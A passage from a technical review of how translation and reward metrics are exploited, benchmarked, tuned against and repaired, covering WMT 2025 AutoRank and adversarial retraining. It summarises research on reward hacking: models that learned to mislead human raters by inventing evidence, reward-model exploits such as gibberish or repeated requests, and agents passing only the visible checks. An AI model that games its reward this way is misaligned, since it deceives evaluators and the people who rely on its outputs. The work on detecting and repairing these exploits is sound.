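| MBR with BLEURT | 1.11 | – | 2.51 |
| MBR with COMET | 1.08 | 2.10 | 2.87 |
| Weakest system | 2.82 | 4.56 | 6.82 |

All the metric-selected sets ranked in the top ten of 16, counting the human references. Most of these translations were probably fine, so selecting translations with a metric does not by itself produce a set of exploits. This is another reason to let raters decide which items are exploits.

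BLEU gave the best results of the three in two language pairs, although it came last of the 13 reference-based metrics in the same year's meta-evaluation. It may have done well here because it gives higher scores to wording that many of the samples share, which keeps the selected translations close to the model's usual output, whereas a neural metric can more easily lead to unusual wording being selected.

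The raters in this experiment did not see the same model's ordinary output, so it is unclear whether selection made the translations better or worse. The published results also pool the metric-selected translations with all the others, so they don't show how much each metric overrated its own choices.

The 2024 evaluation by Kovacs and colleagues comes closer to a benchmark of exploits. It compared 15 translations of each source in two language pairs and 11 in the other four, for a total of 29,600 translations. Rating them all would take 740 hours at 90 seconds each. Most of the translations were selected using a metric or a combination of metrics, but the set also included greedy decoding outputs and human references. The evaluation had no second rater and no controls of similar length and fluency.

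### Bias against the attacked metric

Kovacs and colleagues also measured how well each metric's scores matched the human ratings of these translations. The table shows rank correlations (Kendall's tau) for seven of the metrics and whether each had chosen one of the rated sets by itself.

| Metric | Chose a set by itself | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|---|
| xCOMET-XXL | Yes | 0.278 | 0.110 |
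| xCOMET-XL | No | 0.335 | 0.126 |
| CometKiwi-XXL | Yes | 0.264 | 0.080 |
| CometKiwi-XL | No | 0.281 | 0.094 |
| MetricX | Yes | 0.252 | 0.065 |
| MetricX-QE | Yes | 0.291 | 0.046 |
| BLEURT | No | 0.279 | 0.128 |

The XXL models did worse than their smaller XL relatives in all four comparisons, although larger models would normally be expected to do at least as well. This is probably because the rated translations include the ones that the XXL models wrongly preferred, but not the XL models' worst mistakes. The differences are mostly small, though MetricX-QE is an exception for Chinese to English, so this is only suggestive. Kovacs and colleagues warn that the translations are a biased sample.

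The remedy is to compare two metrics only on exploits that came from attacks on other metrics. In this invented example, the researchers attacked metrics A, B and C but not D. The table shows how often each metric agreed with the raters.

| Metric | Exploits of A | Exploits of B | Exploits of C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 60% | 70% | 50% |
| B | 65% | 25% | 60% | 50% |
| C | 75% | 70% | 35% | 60% |
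| D | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

C and D have the same average, but C is clearly better on the exploits of A and B, which target neither C nor D. A and B also have the same average, although A does better on the exploits of C.

This comparison is still unfair if two metrics are closely related. An attack on one COMET model is partly an attack on the others, so it makes sense to leave out exploits of any metric from the same family.

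### Errors designed by hand

A challenge set starts from a known type of error instead of a search. Each item usually pairs a correct translation with one that contains the error, and the metric has to score the correct one higher. WMT added a contest for such sets in 2022. Teams called Breakers submitted the pairs, metric developers scored all the translations without knowing which were correct, and the Breakers analysed the results.

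Freitag and colleagues describe four sets:

- ACES has 36,499 examples in 146 language pairs. They cover 68 phenomena, from changed characters to errors that require knowledge of the world.
- SMAUG has 632 examples, made by altering names, numbers or meaning in human translations, or by adding or removing content.
- Huawei's set has 721 Chinese–English examples, which include wrong dates, unit conversions and negations.
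- A set from the German research centre DFKI has 19,347 examples, collected from the outputs of 145 translation systems.

Challenge sets take little work to build because nobody has to rate the items, and a failure shows which error the metric missed. On the DFKI set, for instance, metrics did worst on names, terminology and units of measurement.

Their main weakness is that they contain only errors someone thought of, and no one would have thought of testing a review of a German hotel. Results on SMAUG varied so much between types of error that Freitag and colleagues consider it hard to predict how a metric will handle an untested type. The pairs can also be too easy, since a metric passes if it scores the version with the error even slightly lower. Amrhein and Sennrich found that such a small penalty often makes no difference in MBR decoding.

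*On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) partly avoids this second problem by inserting artificial errors into good texts and checking whether the score falls by a reasonable amount, not just whether it falls.

WMT mostly collects translations from fairly good systems, so the Metric Score Landscape Challenge adds low-quality translations and odd outputs, such as empty ones. These are useful in an exploit benchmark too, because an optimiser can produce similar outputs. But they come from weak systems or a list of oddities, so they don't show which mistakes a metric scores highest.

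### Hard to translate or hard to score?

Much recent work makes tests harder by choosing difficult inputs, because strong systems now score almost equally well on older test sets. In *HardMTBench*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that 22 systems scored within 7.87 points of one another on the Chinese–English part of FLORES-200, a popular test set. Their benchmark uses texts about finance, healthcare, law, and science and technology.

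Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) made the same complaint in the subtitle of *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, "Time to Stop Evaluating on ...". One solution is difficulty sampling, which keeps the source texts that a program predicts will be hardest to translate. Another, MT-breaker, uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite a text to make it harder for a particular translation system, with that system's outputs as feedback.

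These methods look for inputs on which translation systems fail, whereas an exploit benchmark needs outputs on which metrics fail. "Il treno parte alle nove" is easy to translate, but the mistranslation "The train leaves at five" is hard to score for a metric that is barely sensitive to numbers. A difficult poem, by contrast, may be translated into such obvious gibberish that any metric can score it.

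But the two kinds of difficulty often occur together. The best evidence is *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026). Its first release has 3,456 examples in 109 languages that people wrote to defeat translation models. One is the English sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record", to be translated into Czech. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all chose a Czech word for female nurses.

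Each contributor also writes a correct translation and one or more verification rules, for example that the word for "nurse" must not imply a woman. An AI verifier checks translations against the rules. An example enters the benchmark only if the contributor's translation passes and all but two of up to ten translation models break a rule. Another contributor then checks that the example is fair and the errors are significant.

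The researchers scored the translations with three automatic methods, and 22 people rated a sample covering 317 examples. The table shows some of the results on a scale from 0 to 100. The verifier and the general judge are both Gemma 4, but only the verifier sees the rules. The researchers used a reference-free version of COMET.

| Translator | Passed all rules | General judge | COMET | Human raters |
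|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor | 99.1 | 78.3 | 60.4 | 81.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.7 | 83.4 | 64.6 | 77.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 18.3 | 80.0 | 64.7 | 61.1 |
| Gemma 4 | 12.0 | 84.8 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Google Translate | 2.9 | 61.8 | 69.8 | 39.4 |

COMET ranked these five translators in the opposite order to the human raters. People rated seven translators in all, and COMET ordered only two of the 21 pairs the same way they did. The general judge gave its highest score to Gemma 4, which is the same model as the judge.

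None of these outputs came from an attack on a metric. The metrics probably fail because they lack the same knowledge that the translation models lack. If a translation model misses that the nurses must be men, a judge of similar ability may miss it too. When the researchers gave language models the rules before translation, the average pass rate rose from 7.3% to 89.8%. The judges' average score also rose, from 68.6 to 85.9, but the score from reference-free MetricX fell from 81.7 to 79.7.

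Hard inputs are therefore worth adding to an exploit benchmark if the researcher can tell the two causes of failure apart. The 200 inputs in the budget could be split evenly between easy and hard, each with both ordinary and metric-selected outputs. If a metric does badly on ordinary outputs for hard inputs, it lacks knowledge. If it does well on ordinary outputs for easy inputs but badly on the selected ones, the search has found a flaw in how it scores.

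Verification rules are also worth copying. Once raters have confirmed an exploit, one of them can write a sentence describing the error, and an AI verifier can then check new outputs for it cheaply. The verifiers' rankings agreed with the human raters much better than those of general judges did (Kendall's tau of 0.905 against 0.349), though both figures are rough because there were so few translators. But each rule covers only the error it describes, so an optimiser could learn to satisfy every rule and still write a terrible translation.

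### Outputs that ordinary systems never produce

Zouhar and colleagues call their benchmark a stress test and say it does not estimate typical quality. Contributors tried an average of ten inputs for each one they submitted, and some submissions are puzzles, such as a sentence to translate into German without using any vowels.

A metric's accuracy on the benchmark depends on how many of the pairs contain an exploit. Suppose a metric judges 90% of ordinary pairs correctly but only 30% of pairs with an exploit. It will score 60% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each, but 88.8% in real use if only 2% of pairs there contain an exploit. Someone who ranks ordinary systems needs the 88.8% figure, but someone who plans to train against the metric should pay more attention to the 30%.

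It helps to record whether each item was found by best-of-n, random edits, training or hand. A user who will score only the outputs of competent systems can then leave out the gibberish from a genetic algorithm. Wang and Simoncelli similarly suggest responding to unnatural images by restricting the cases in which one relies on the model.

### When raters disagree

In Wang and Simoncelli's experiment, people gave very different answers about some of the noisiest images with equal SSIM. More ratings would not necessarily have produced a right answer, because people may mind different kinds of damage. Showing each person the same pair twice helps distinguish differences in preference from noise. If people contradict themselves, the ratings are noisy, but if they are consistent and disagree with one another, they have different preferences.

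When raters disagree on some items, it is better to publish the individual ratings and report results with and without those items than to quietly remove them. Removing them all would leave mostly obvious errors.

A metric can agree with human raters more often than they agree with each other, so low agreement between raters doesn't set an upper limit on a metric's agreement with them. Suppose each rater independently picks the better of two outputs 75% of the time. Two raters will then agree on 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, of pairs, but a metric that always picks the better output will agree with each of them on 75%.

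Sometimes the raters agree for a bad reason. Freitag and colleagues compared metrics with two other human evaluations from 2022. MetricX came first and BLEU second to last in the evaluation where mostly professional bilingual raters compared translations with the source. A variant of BLEU came first and MetricX eleventh when crowdworkers compared translations with a reference. The language pairs differed, so the two rankings aren't directly comparable. But the organisers had already discarded 63% of the crowdworkers' ratings for failing quality checks, and they suspect that the rest came largely from people who quickly matched words with the reference. A benchmark built on such ratings would have rewarded metrics that also match words with the reference.

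### When raters are fooled

Some exploits may fool people as well as metrics. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes this more likely. They trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then judged whether the outputs were correct. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

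| Task | Change in approval (percentage points) | Raters' errors before training | Raters' errors after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions, specialised reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models barely became more accurate, but people approved of their outputs more often. Each question had only two possible answers, and with the specialised reward model, raters did worse than random guessing. The trained models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence. In the programming task, the reward came from passing two simple tests. Raters typically wrote two or three simple tests of their own and overlooked many of the faults that the reward tests missed.

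These results are disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that much of the evidence may be explained by major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When they corrected the bugs in one experiment, they found no support for the original claims. They don't dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

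The study is therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, and somewhat better evidence that people in a hurry accept wrong outputs, whatever caused them. Even before training, raters were wrong about more than 40% of the answers, so three minutes was clearly too short for passages averaging about 5,000 tokens.

The Last Translation Benchmark offers a milder example. Its raters scored each translation twice, first without the verification rules and then with them. The contributors' translations led Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 4.4 points without the rules and by 22.7 points with them. The raters may have missed errors at first, or they may have noticed them and thought them less serious than the contributors did. In the second case, the rules would be changing the raters' judgment rather than helping them find errors, so it makes sense to collect ratings without the rules first,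 as Zouhar and colleagues did.

Researchers can measure how often a benchmark's raters miss errors by inserting serious errors into some of the outputs. A convincing error tends to fool more than one rater, so two raters who each miss 30% of the inserted errors will usually both miss more than the 9% expected if their misses were independent. Adding more raters of the same kind is therefore less useful than sending a sample of outputs to experts with no time limit. The sample should include exploits that the first raters rated highly, since those are most likely to have fooled them.

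## Reading rankings when systems were tuned to the metric

When developers tune a system to a metric, the system's rank under that metric or a closely related one becomes hard to interpret. The best-documented case is WMT's 2025 translation task, which released an automatic ranking first and a human ranking later. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter Tencent model, came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair except English to Bhojpuri. Human raters put it in the top group for only three of the 16 pairs they evaluated.

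### How AutoRank worked

WMT called its automatic ranking AutoRank. For most language pairs, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* combined five scores for each system. Two came from AI judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A, using the GEMBA-ESA prompt without a reference. Two came from xCOMET-XL and MetricX-24, trained metrics that use a reference. The fifth came from COMETKiwi-XL, a trained QE metric. The organisers hoped that metrics of different types would make up for one another's weaknesses.

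These scores have different scales, so AutoRank first converted each one to

z = (score − median system's score) / (best system's score − 25th percentile).

Dividing by this distance instead of the full range keeps one very bad system from pushing all the other systems' scores close together. AutoRank then averaged each system's five z values and rescaled the averages so that the best of N systems got 1 and the worst got N. The system in second place can therefore have an AutoRank of 2.5.

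The table applies the formula to the published scores of two of the 37 systems for English to Egyptian Arabic.

| Metric | Shy-hunyuan-MT | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| COMETKiwi-XL | 0.80 | −0.14 |
| xCOMET-XL | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| MetricX-24 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Command A as judge | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.62 | 0.27 |

The worst system averaged −1.68, so GPT-4.1's AutoRank was 1 + 36 × (0.62 − 0.27)/(0.62 + 1.68), or 6.5. Shy-hunyuan-MT's was 1.

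Human raters later scored GPT-4.1 at 77.0 out of 100 and Shy-hunyuan-MT at 3.2. Both judges also ranked GPT-4.1 higher, but the three trained metrics reversed the order in the average. Different weights would not have helped much. Even if the two judges together had counted for half of the average, Shy-hunyuan-MT would still have won by 0.58 to 0.32, because the judges' scores for the two systems differed only modestly.

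AutoRank also decided which systems people would rate. WMT first took the eight highest-ranked "constrained" systems, which have open weights and at most 20 billion parameters, then added the highest-ranked of the remaining systems until it had about 18. A system tuned to the metric could therefore take a better system's place in the human evaluation. For any system left out, AutoRank remained the official result.

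### What the human raters found

Kocmi and colleagues give each system a range of ranks, which extends up and down until it reaches a system with a significantly different score. Systems whose ranges overlap form a cluster. Among the machine systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top cluster in 14 of 16 language pairs. The table compares it with Shy-hunyuan-MT for some of these pairs. The Korean scores use MQM, where closer to 0 is better. The ranks also count the human reference.

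| Language pair | Shy-hunyuan-MT: AutoRank | Shy-hunyuan-MT: human score (rank) | Gemini 2.5 Pro: human score (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean | 1.0 | −2.5 (1–3) | −2.7 (1–3) |
| English to Czech | 1.0 | 87.1 (2) | 88.7 (1) |
| English to Japanese | 1.0 | 79.9 (8–12) | 85.8 (2–4) |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 1.0 | 3.2 (11–16) | 60.6 (4) |
| English to Bhojpuri | 11.5 | 1.7 (19) | 94.9 (1) |

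First place in the automatic ranking thus corresponded to a share of the top cluster in Korean, a middle position in Japanese and a very poor result in Egyptian Arabic.

Shy-hunyuan-MT was still a very good system for its size. It was the best constrained system in ten language pairs, and raters scored its English to Russian translations almost ten points above the human reference. The 2025 results don't show that a tuned system is a bad one.

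The Japanese result is also less exact than it looks. When all the Japanese annotators rated the same set of translations, the correlation between their scores averaged only 0.28. But each system received 378 ratings, so its average is much more reliable than any single score, and six machine systems finished clearly ahead of Shy-hunyuan-MT.

### Was tuning the cause?

Kocmi and colleagues suggest the gap may come from Shy-hunyuan-MT's training, which used GRPO with rewards from xCOMET-XXL and a GEMBA judge running on DeepSeek V3. AutoRank used neither of these exactly, but it included a smaller xCOMET model and two judges with a similar prompt. The organisers saw similar falls for other systems, at least some of which had used metrics in training or to choose outputs.

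The individual scores for English to Czech fit this explanation. All three trained metrics put Shy-hunyuan-MT above Gemini 2.5 Pro, while both AI judges put Gemini slightly ahead, as the human raters did. The pattern is clearer for Laniqo, whose developers used QE and MBR decoding to select translations. It had the second-highest xCOMET score overall, but both judges gave it the lowest score of any system that people later rated. The raters placed it 17th to 19th out of 20. A large disagreement between trained metrics and AI judges is therefore a useful warning sign.

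However, tuning can't be the only cause of the result in Egyptian Arabic. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety, instead of the Egyptian dialect. WMT told raters to give 0 to a translation in the wrong language, which would explain scores as low as 3.2. Systems not known to have been tuned for WMT did just as badly. The organisers collected translations from Aya Expanse 8B, a general model, which scored 2.0, and from a commercial translation service, which scored 1.7. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 80 on stories, social media and speech but 0.9 on news, perhaps because it translated the news into formal Arabic, the usual variety for news articles.

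QE metrics without a target-language input can easily miss this error, but they do catch some output in the wrong language. When the organisers submitted the untranslated source as a translation, COMETKiwi-XL gave it 0.23, compared with 0.55 for the human reference. The metric's weakness in Egyptian Arabic was probably narrower, since the output was a fluent and possibly accurate translation into a closely related variety.

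The two language pairs that WMT scored with chrF++ alone don't settle the matter either. In Bhojpuri, chrF++ put Shy-hunyuan-MT low, and the raters gave it 1.7 out of 100, so its low position reflects poor translation rather than the lack of a neural metric to inflate its score. In Maasai, chrF++ put it first and the raters put it sixth, but the raters' ranking means little because they gave even the human reference only 9.6.

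### Comparing a system with its untuned version

A better test compares two versions of the same system. Cohere's Command A took part as an ordinary language model, and the company also entered CommandA-WMT, a version adapted for translation. The adapted version reasons step by step and uses MBR decoding with MetricX to choose from 20 candidates. Raters scored both versions in eight language pairs.

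| Language pair | AutoRank: original | AutoRank: adapted | Human score: original | Human score: adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Czech | 8.8 | 3.6 | 76.4 | 82.6 |
| English to Ukrainian | 7.4 | 3.9 | 84.0 | 86.3 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 4.6 | 1.3 | 86.4 | 88.7 |
| Czech to German | 4.8 | 2.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 | 4.1 | 74.0 | 34.6 |
| English to Italian | 8.4 | 2.6 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
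| English to Korean | 6.0 | 2.9 | −4.7 | −4.3 |
| English to Maasai | 7.9 | 6.4 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

AutoRank improved in all eight. According to the raters' rank ranges, the translations became clearly better in the first three and clearly worse in the next two, and the last three were too close to call. The sharp drop in Egyptian Arabic suggests that tuning can worsen the dialect problem. If some of the 20 candidates were in Modern Standard Arabic and MetricX scored them higher, MBR decoding would have picked them.

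Google's GemTrans allows a similar comparison. Its developers fine-tuned Gemma 3 on synthetic translations and then used reinforcement learning with translation metrics as the reward. In five language pairs, raters also scored the original 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. AutoRank again improved in all five, but the raters' scores clearly improved only for English to Estonian, from 45.9 to 51.7.

Across the two systems, AutoRank improved in all 13 comparisons, while the raters found a clear improvement in four and a clear decline in two. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of metric tuning, because both developers also changed other things. The sample is also biased, since people rated only systems with a good enough AutoRank. For English to Russian, they rated CommandA-WMT but not Command A. Still, the comparisons give a fairer picture than Shy-hunyuan-MT alone. Tuned systems often did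 improve, but AutoRank was of little use for identifying which improvements were real.

### How WMT responded in 2026

In March, Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that people would rate every system and that automatic metrics would no longer decide which ones to drop. The detailed plans (WMT, 2026) still allowed WMT to remove obviously broken systems and, if there were far too many entries, the worst unconstrained ones. WMT also decided not to publish a preliminary automatic ranking. Raters would use the contrastive version of ESA.

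Rating everything is expensive, so the plan included dynamic sampling, in which WMT gradually collects fewer ratings for the weaker systems. Suppose there are 20 systems and money for 4,000 ratings. An equal split gives each system 200. If every system instead gets 100 at first and the remaining 2,000 go to the best eight, those eight end up with 350 each. Their standard errors shrink by about a quarter, while those of the other 12 grow by about 40%. That is a good trade if most readers want to know which system is best. Unlike in 2025, human ratings decide which systems count as weak.

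Another change could make reference-based metrics less reliable. In 2025, WMT forbade its translators to start from machine translation because doing so would bias the evaluation. In 2026, it encouraged them to edit machine translations and planned no human reference for many language pairs. An edited reference tends to resemble the output of the system that produced the draft, so a reference-based metric may favour that system. This matters less when people decide the ranking, but a lot to anyone who later uses the references to test metrics.

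By late July, WMT (2026) had removed English to Korean and English to Japanese from its evaluation of metrics because it could not get human ratings for Korean and might not get them for Japanese. Both are among the language pairs in which Shy-hunyuan-MT's human results had differed so much the year before.

*Hy-MT3* cites WMT's two findings papers for 2026. One is subtitled "Contrastive dynamic human evaluation at scale", so the new design evidently went ahead. According to the other's subtitle, compact open models are competitive quality evaluators. Cheap, capable judges help evaluation, but they also make it easier for developers to tune their systems to a judge.

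*UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes a series of candidate translations, each meant to improve on the last. Language models then compare the candidates in pairs, and the system chooses the one with the most votes. On WMT's 2025 data, comparing candidates in pairs gave better results than scoring each one separately. If WMT had ranked the 2026 entries with AI judges, this system would probably have had an unfair advantage, because language models had already chosen its translations.

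Human rankings have limits too. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) introduces a more detailed rating protocol, RATE, and applies it to eight systems from WMT. WMT's own ratings of the same translations placed seven of the eight systems in a single cluster. RATE separated the systems into seven clusters, and the paper's own, apparently more careful, use of ESA separated them into six. Systems that share first place at WMT may therefore have real differences that the ratings were too noisy to reveal.

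### Correcting metric scores with a human sample

Someone who can afford a few hundred human ratings doesn't have to choose between those ratings and a metric. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, combine the two with a statistical method called prediction-powered inference. A metric scores both systems on every input, and people rate both on a random sample of the inputs. The estimated difference in quality between the systems is

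d = h + λ(m_U − m_L),

where h is the average difference in human ratings on the sample, m_L is the average difference in metric scores on the same sample, and m_U is the average difference in metric scores on the unrated inputs. The weight λ controls how much the metric counts.

Suppose system A was tuned to the metric and system B was not. There are 4,000 inputs, and people rate 400 of them. On the 3,600 unrated inputs, the metric puts A ahead by 5 points. On the rated inputs, it puts A ahead by 6, but people put A behind by 2. With λ at 0.45, the estimate is

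d = −2 + 0.45 × (5 − 6) = −2.45.

The human ratings show that A is worse, and the metric adjusts the estimate only slightly. Judging by the metric, the rated inputs happened to suit A slightly better than the unrated ones, so A's true deficit is probably a little larger than 2 points.

This works well for tuned systems because constant inflation of their metric scores cancels out. If the metric overrated A by another 10 points on every input, A's leads would be 15 and 16 instead of 5 and 6, but the estimate would still be −2.45. If the inflation varies between inputs, the method is still unbiased for any fixed λ, as long as the rated inputs are a random sample.

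The best value of λ depends on how closely the metric's differences follow the human ones:

λ = Cov(human difference, metric difference) / [(1 + L/U) × Var(metric difference)].

L is the number of rated inputs and U the number of unrated ones. In the example, suppose both kinds of difference have a standard deviation of 20 points and their correlation is 0.5. Then λ = 200/(1.11 × 400) = 0.45. Human ratings alone would give an estimate of −2.0 with a standard error of 1.0. The combined estimate has a standard error of 0.88. Reaching that standard error with human ratings alone would take about 516 rated inputs instead of 400.

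With an unlimited supply of unrated inputs, the share of human ratings saved is the square of the metric's correlation with human ratings. A correlation of 0.5 saves 25%, and 0.2 saves 4%. Gao, Sicilia and Shi rank metrics by this squared correlation, averaged over all pairs of systems. A metric with a negative correlation can still rank high, because λ then becomes negative too.

If tuning has left the metric uncorrelated with quality, the best λ is close to zero and the method relies on the human ratings instead. This makes it much safer than AutoRank, and safer than MINTADJUST, which doesn't use human ratings to correct an inflated score. But it can't make an uninformative metric useful again. It also corrects only the average, so it can't identify which of A's outputs are bad.

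Researchers need to choose the human-rated sample carefully. WMT's 2025 raters saw the half of the test set on which the systems' translations differed most, which is a sensible way to separate systems but isn't a random sample. Researchers also have to estimate λ from the ratings, and the estimate is unreliable when there are only a few dozen. Having people rate both systems on the same inputs is usually best, and was generally more efficient on the six WMT datasets in the study.

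### Leaderboards for chatbots and agents

Chatbot leaderboards that use AI judges have the same weakness as AutoRank. In the extreme case, null models with no skill outscored real chatbots on such benchmarks. Rankings based on human votes avoid flaws specific to AI judges, but developers can still gain an advantage by choosing what to submit.

Suppose a developer privately enters 20 equally good versions of a chatbot on a leaderboard where each score has a standard error of 10 points, then publishes only the highest score. On average, that score will be about 19 points too high, even though every voter was honest and no version exploited the metric. Rescoring the chosen version with new votes would remove this advantage, but not the advantage of a version that pleases voters with style instead of substance.

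A program often checks whether an agent succeeded at a task. If it checks only a few cases, an agent can pass by handling only those. An evaluator can test for this by hiding some checks and comparing the pass rates on the hidden and public ones.

### What developers should disclose

A reader can't judge a score without knowing where the developers used that metric or a related one. WMT's 2025 entries show how many opportunities there are:

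| Stage | What to disclose | Example from WMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a base model | The metric that picked it | IRB-MT chose Gemma 3 12B with help from MetricX-24 |
| Filtering training data | The metric and the cut-off | WMT supplied COMETKiwi scores for most of its recommended data |
| Training | Every reward and its weight | Shy-hunyuan-MT used xCOMET-XXL and an AI judge |
| Selecting outputs | The metric and the number of candidates | Kaze-MT chose from 512 candidates with three QE metrics |
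| Evaluation | Which scores come from the same or related metrics | AutoRank included relatives of most of the metrics above |

Developers should also give the exact version of each metric and, for an AI judge, the prompt.

A description of the final system can miss tuning that happened through its training data. The University of Amsterdam's 2025 entry produced its translations with plain beam search and no metric, but its developers had trained it on GPT-4o-mini translations that scored highest among several candidates on COMETKiwi-XXL. In some languages, the trained model then scored higher on COMETKiwi-XXL than those selected translations. The developers think it combined the strengths of two models. That may be right, but it could also have learned what raises COMETKiwi scores. The organisers' summary table lists the entry as ordinary fine-tuning on synthetic data.

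A system can also inherit tuning from its base model. For 2026, WMT recommended the open Hunyuan model as a starting point and provided a tutorial on fine-tuning it. A team that follows this advice may end up with a system tuned to xCOMET without ever using the metric. Developers should therefore list the metrics used to build their base model and synthetic data, as well as those they used themselves, and write "unknown" where they can't find out.

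Three of WMT's 2025 entrants provided no paper, and the organisers had no information on how those systems worked. An undocumented system may have been tuned to the metric, so its automatic scores deserve the same caution as those of a system known to have been tuned. In 2026, WMT accepted only systems whose developers had filled in a questionnaire about the model, and it still required a paper on each one.

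In a results table, it helps to mark every score from a metric that influenced the system, or from a closely related metric, and to put at least one unrelated metric next to it. If the untuned version of the system is available, its scores belong in the same table. A claim that one system is better than another should rest on the unmarked scores and, if possible, on human ratings of a random sample of outputs.

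## Repairing a metric and attacking it again

Once people have confirmed some exploits, the obvious repair is to retrain the metric on them. Other repairs combine several metrics or change what the metric measures. Any of these can remove the known exploits and still leave the metric about as easy to exploit as before, because an attacker only has to find a different exploit. Testing a repair therefore requires attacking the repaired metric again with a new search.

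### Retraining on synthetic mistakes

Developers can generate some bad outputs with a program instead of searching for them. For *MetricX-24* (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024), Google's team altered old WMT data in seven ways and gave each kind of example a penalty between 0 (perfect) and 25. Empty translations, random words and fluent but unrelated sentences all got 25. A translation with part of its text missing got 5 to 25, and one missing only its final punctuation mark got 1. An exact copy of the reference got 0. The training data included at most one synthetic example of each kind per 100 real ones.

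The team then tested the metric on pairs of damaged and undamaged translations. The table shows how often it scored the undamaged one better.

| Damage | MetricX-23 | MetricX-24 without synthetic examples | MetricX-24 with synthetic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty translation | 100.0% | 53.6% | 97.3% |
| Fluent but unrelated | 88.1% | 92.1% | 98.7% |
| Missing text | 57.8% | 82.3% | 96.3% |
| Translation written twice | 38.1% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
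| Missing final punctuation | 66.0% | 85.6% | 82.4% |

The synthetic examples helped a lot with empty translations and missing text. They changed segment-level agreement with human ratings by less than 0.7 percentage points in each of three language pairs, so the repair did little or no harm, although the team trained each version only once.

The examples didn't help with punctuation. Juraska and colleagues suspect this is because they removed the punctuation from references, which they assumed were perfect. If a reference actually deserves a penalty of 3, the copy without its full stop still gets a penalty of 1, so the metric learns that removing the full stop improved the translation.

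A high score on such pairs can also give false confidence. MetricX-24 handled translations written twice so well that the team left them out of its final training data. But the smallest model that Liu and colleagues trained against reference-free MetricX learned to write every translation twice. The figures in the table come from scoring with a reference, so it makes sense to test a repair with the same inputs the metric will have when it is used.

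A metric can also pass a pair test but penalise the error too little to stop an optimiser from exploiting it. This was part of the problem with COMET even after retraining.

### Training on the results of an attack

Adversarial training uses a search to find the bad examples. Bukharin and colleagues trained a language model to attack one reward model, R₁, with the help of a second, R₂. The attacker's reward was

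R₁ − λR₂,

as long as R₁ scored the response above the average ordinary response. Otherwise the attacker got a much lower reward. They set λ to between 8 and 12. This invented example shows why it needs to be large.

| Response | R₁ | R₂ | R₁ − R₂ | R₁ − 10R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent answer | 6.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | −14.0 |
| Exploit | 1.5 | −2.0 | 3.5 | 21.5 |

With equal weights, the attacker would choose the excellent answer, because the two models score its quality differently. In the researchers' own test, equal weights cut the attack's success rate from 93% to 16%.

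Each of the three public reward models attacked had a different weakness. One gave high scores to answers that just repeated the request, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation.

For the repair, the researchers used their own 8-billion-parameter reward models. They paired each exploit with an ordinary answer, labelled the ordinary answer as better, and added about 1,000 such pairs to the training data. They then trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds of retraining, the attack no longer worked. The repaired model scored 84.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.3 for a normally trained one, so the repair did not reduce ordinary accuracy.

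Training a chatbot against the repaired reward model partly tested the repair with a different method. The chatbot stayed better than its starting version for two to three times as many steps as with a normal reward model. In a simulation with a gold model, the best result improved only slightly, so the main benefit was that the decline came later. The whole procedure took 672 GPU hours instead of 224.

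Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the trained chatbot worse, perhaps because the exploits were too similar to one another. The labels may also have been a problem, since nobody checked them. People had confirmed only 79% of the attacks on one of the public models. If the training pairs were equally unreliable, about a fifth of them would train the reward model to reject an answer that is no worse than the other.

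### Teaching judges to reject empty answers

Zhao and colleagues repaired an AI judge that accepted blank or generic answers. They started with 160,000 answers that a larger model had marked right or wrong. They added 20,000 opening sentences taken from full solutions, all marked wrong, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the combined data.

The ten trivial answers from the earlier test, none of which were in the training data, fooled the judge 0.1% of the time on average, down from 12.6%. Most of this improvement came from the 160,000 ordinary examples, since a judge trained on those alone was fooled only 1.1% of the time. Adding the opening sentences made more difference in the worst case, where it reduced the rate from 11.5% to 2.9%. Agreement with people was almost the same for both trained judges (a kappa of 0.90 with the openings and 0.91 without).

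*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) attacked this judge again with short, ordinary-looking strings found by a search on other judges. On four datasets, at least one string worked for between 2% and 10% of questions, while the original ten answers almost never worked. However, the new pools could contain hundreds of strings. If each of 500 strings worked independently on one question in 10,000, at least one would work on about 5% of questions. The result shows that the judge can still be exploited, but not that a typical new string works much more often than the old ones.

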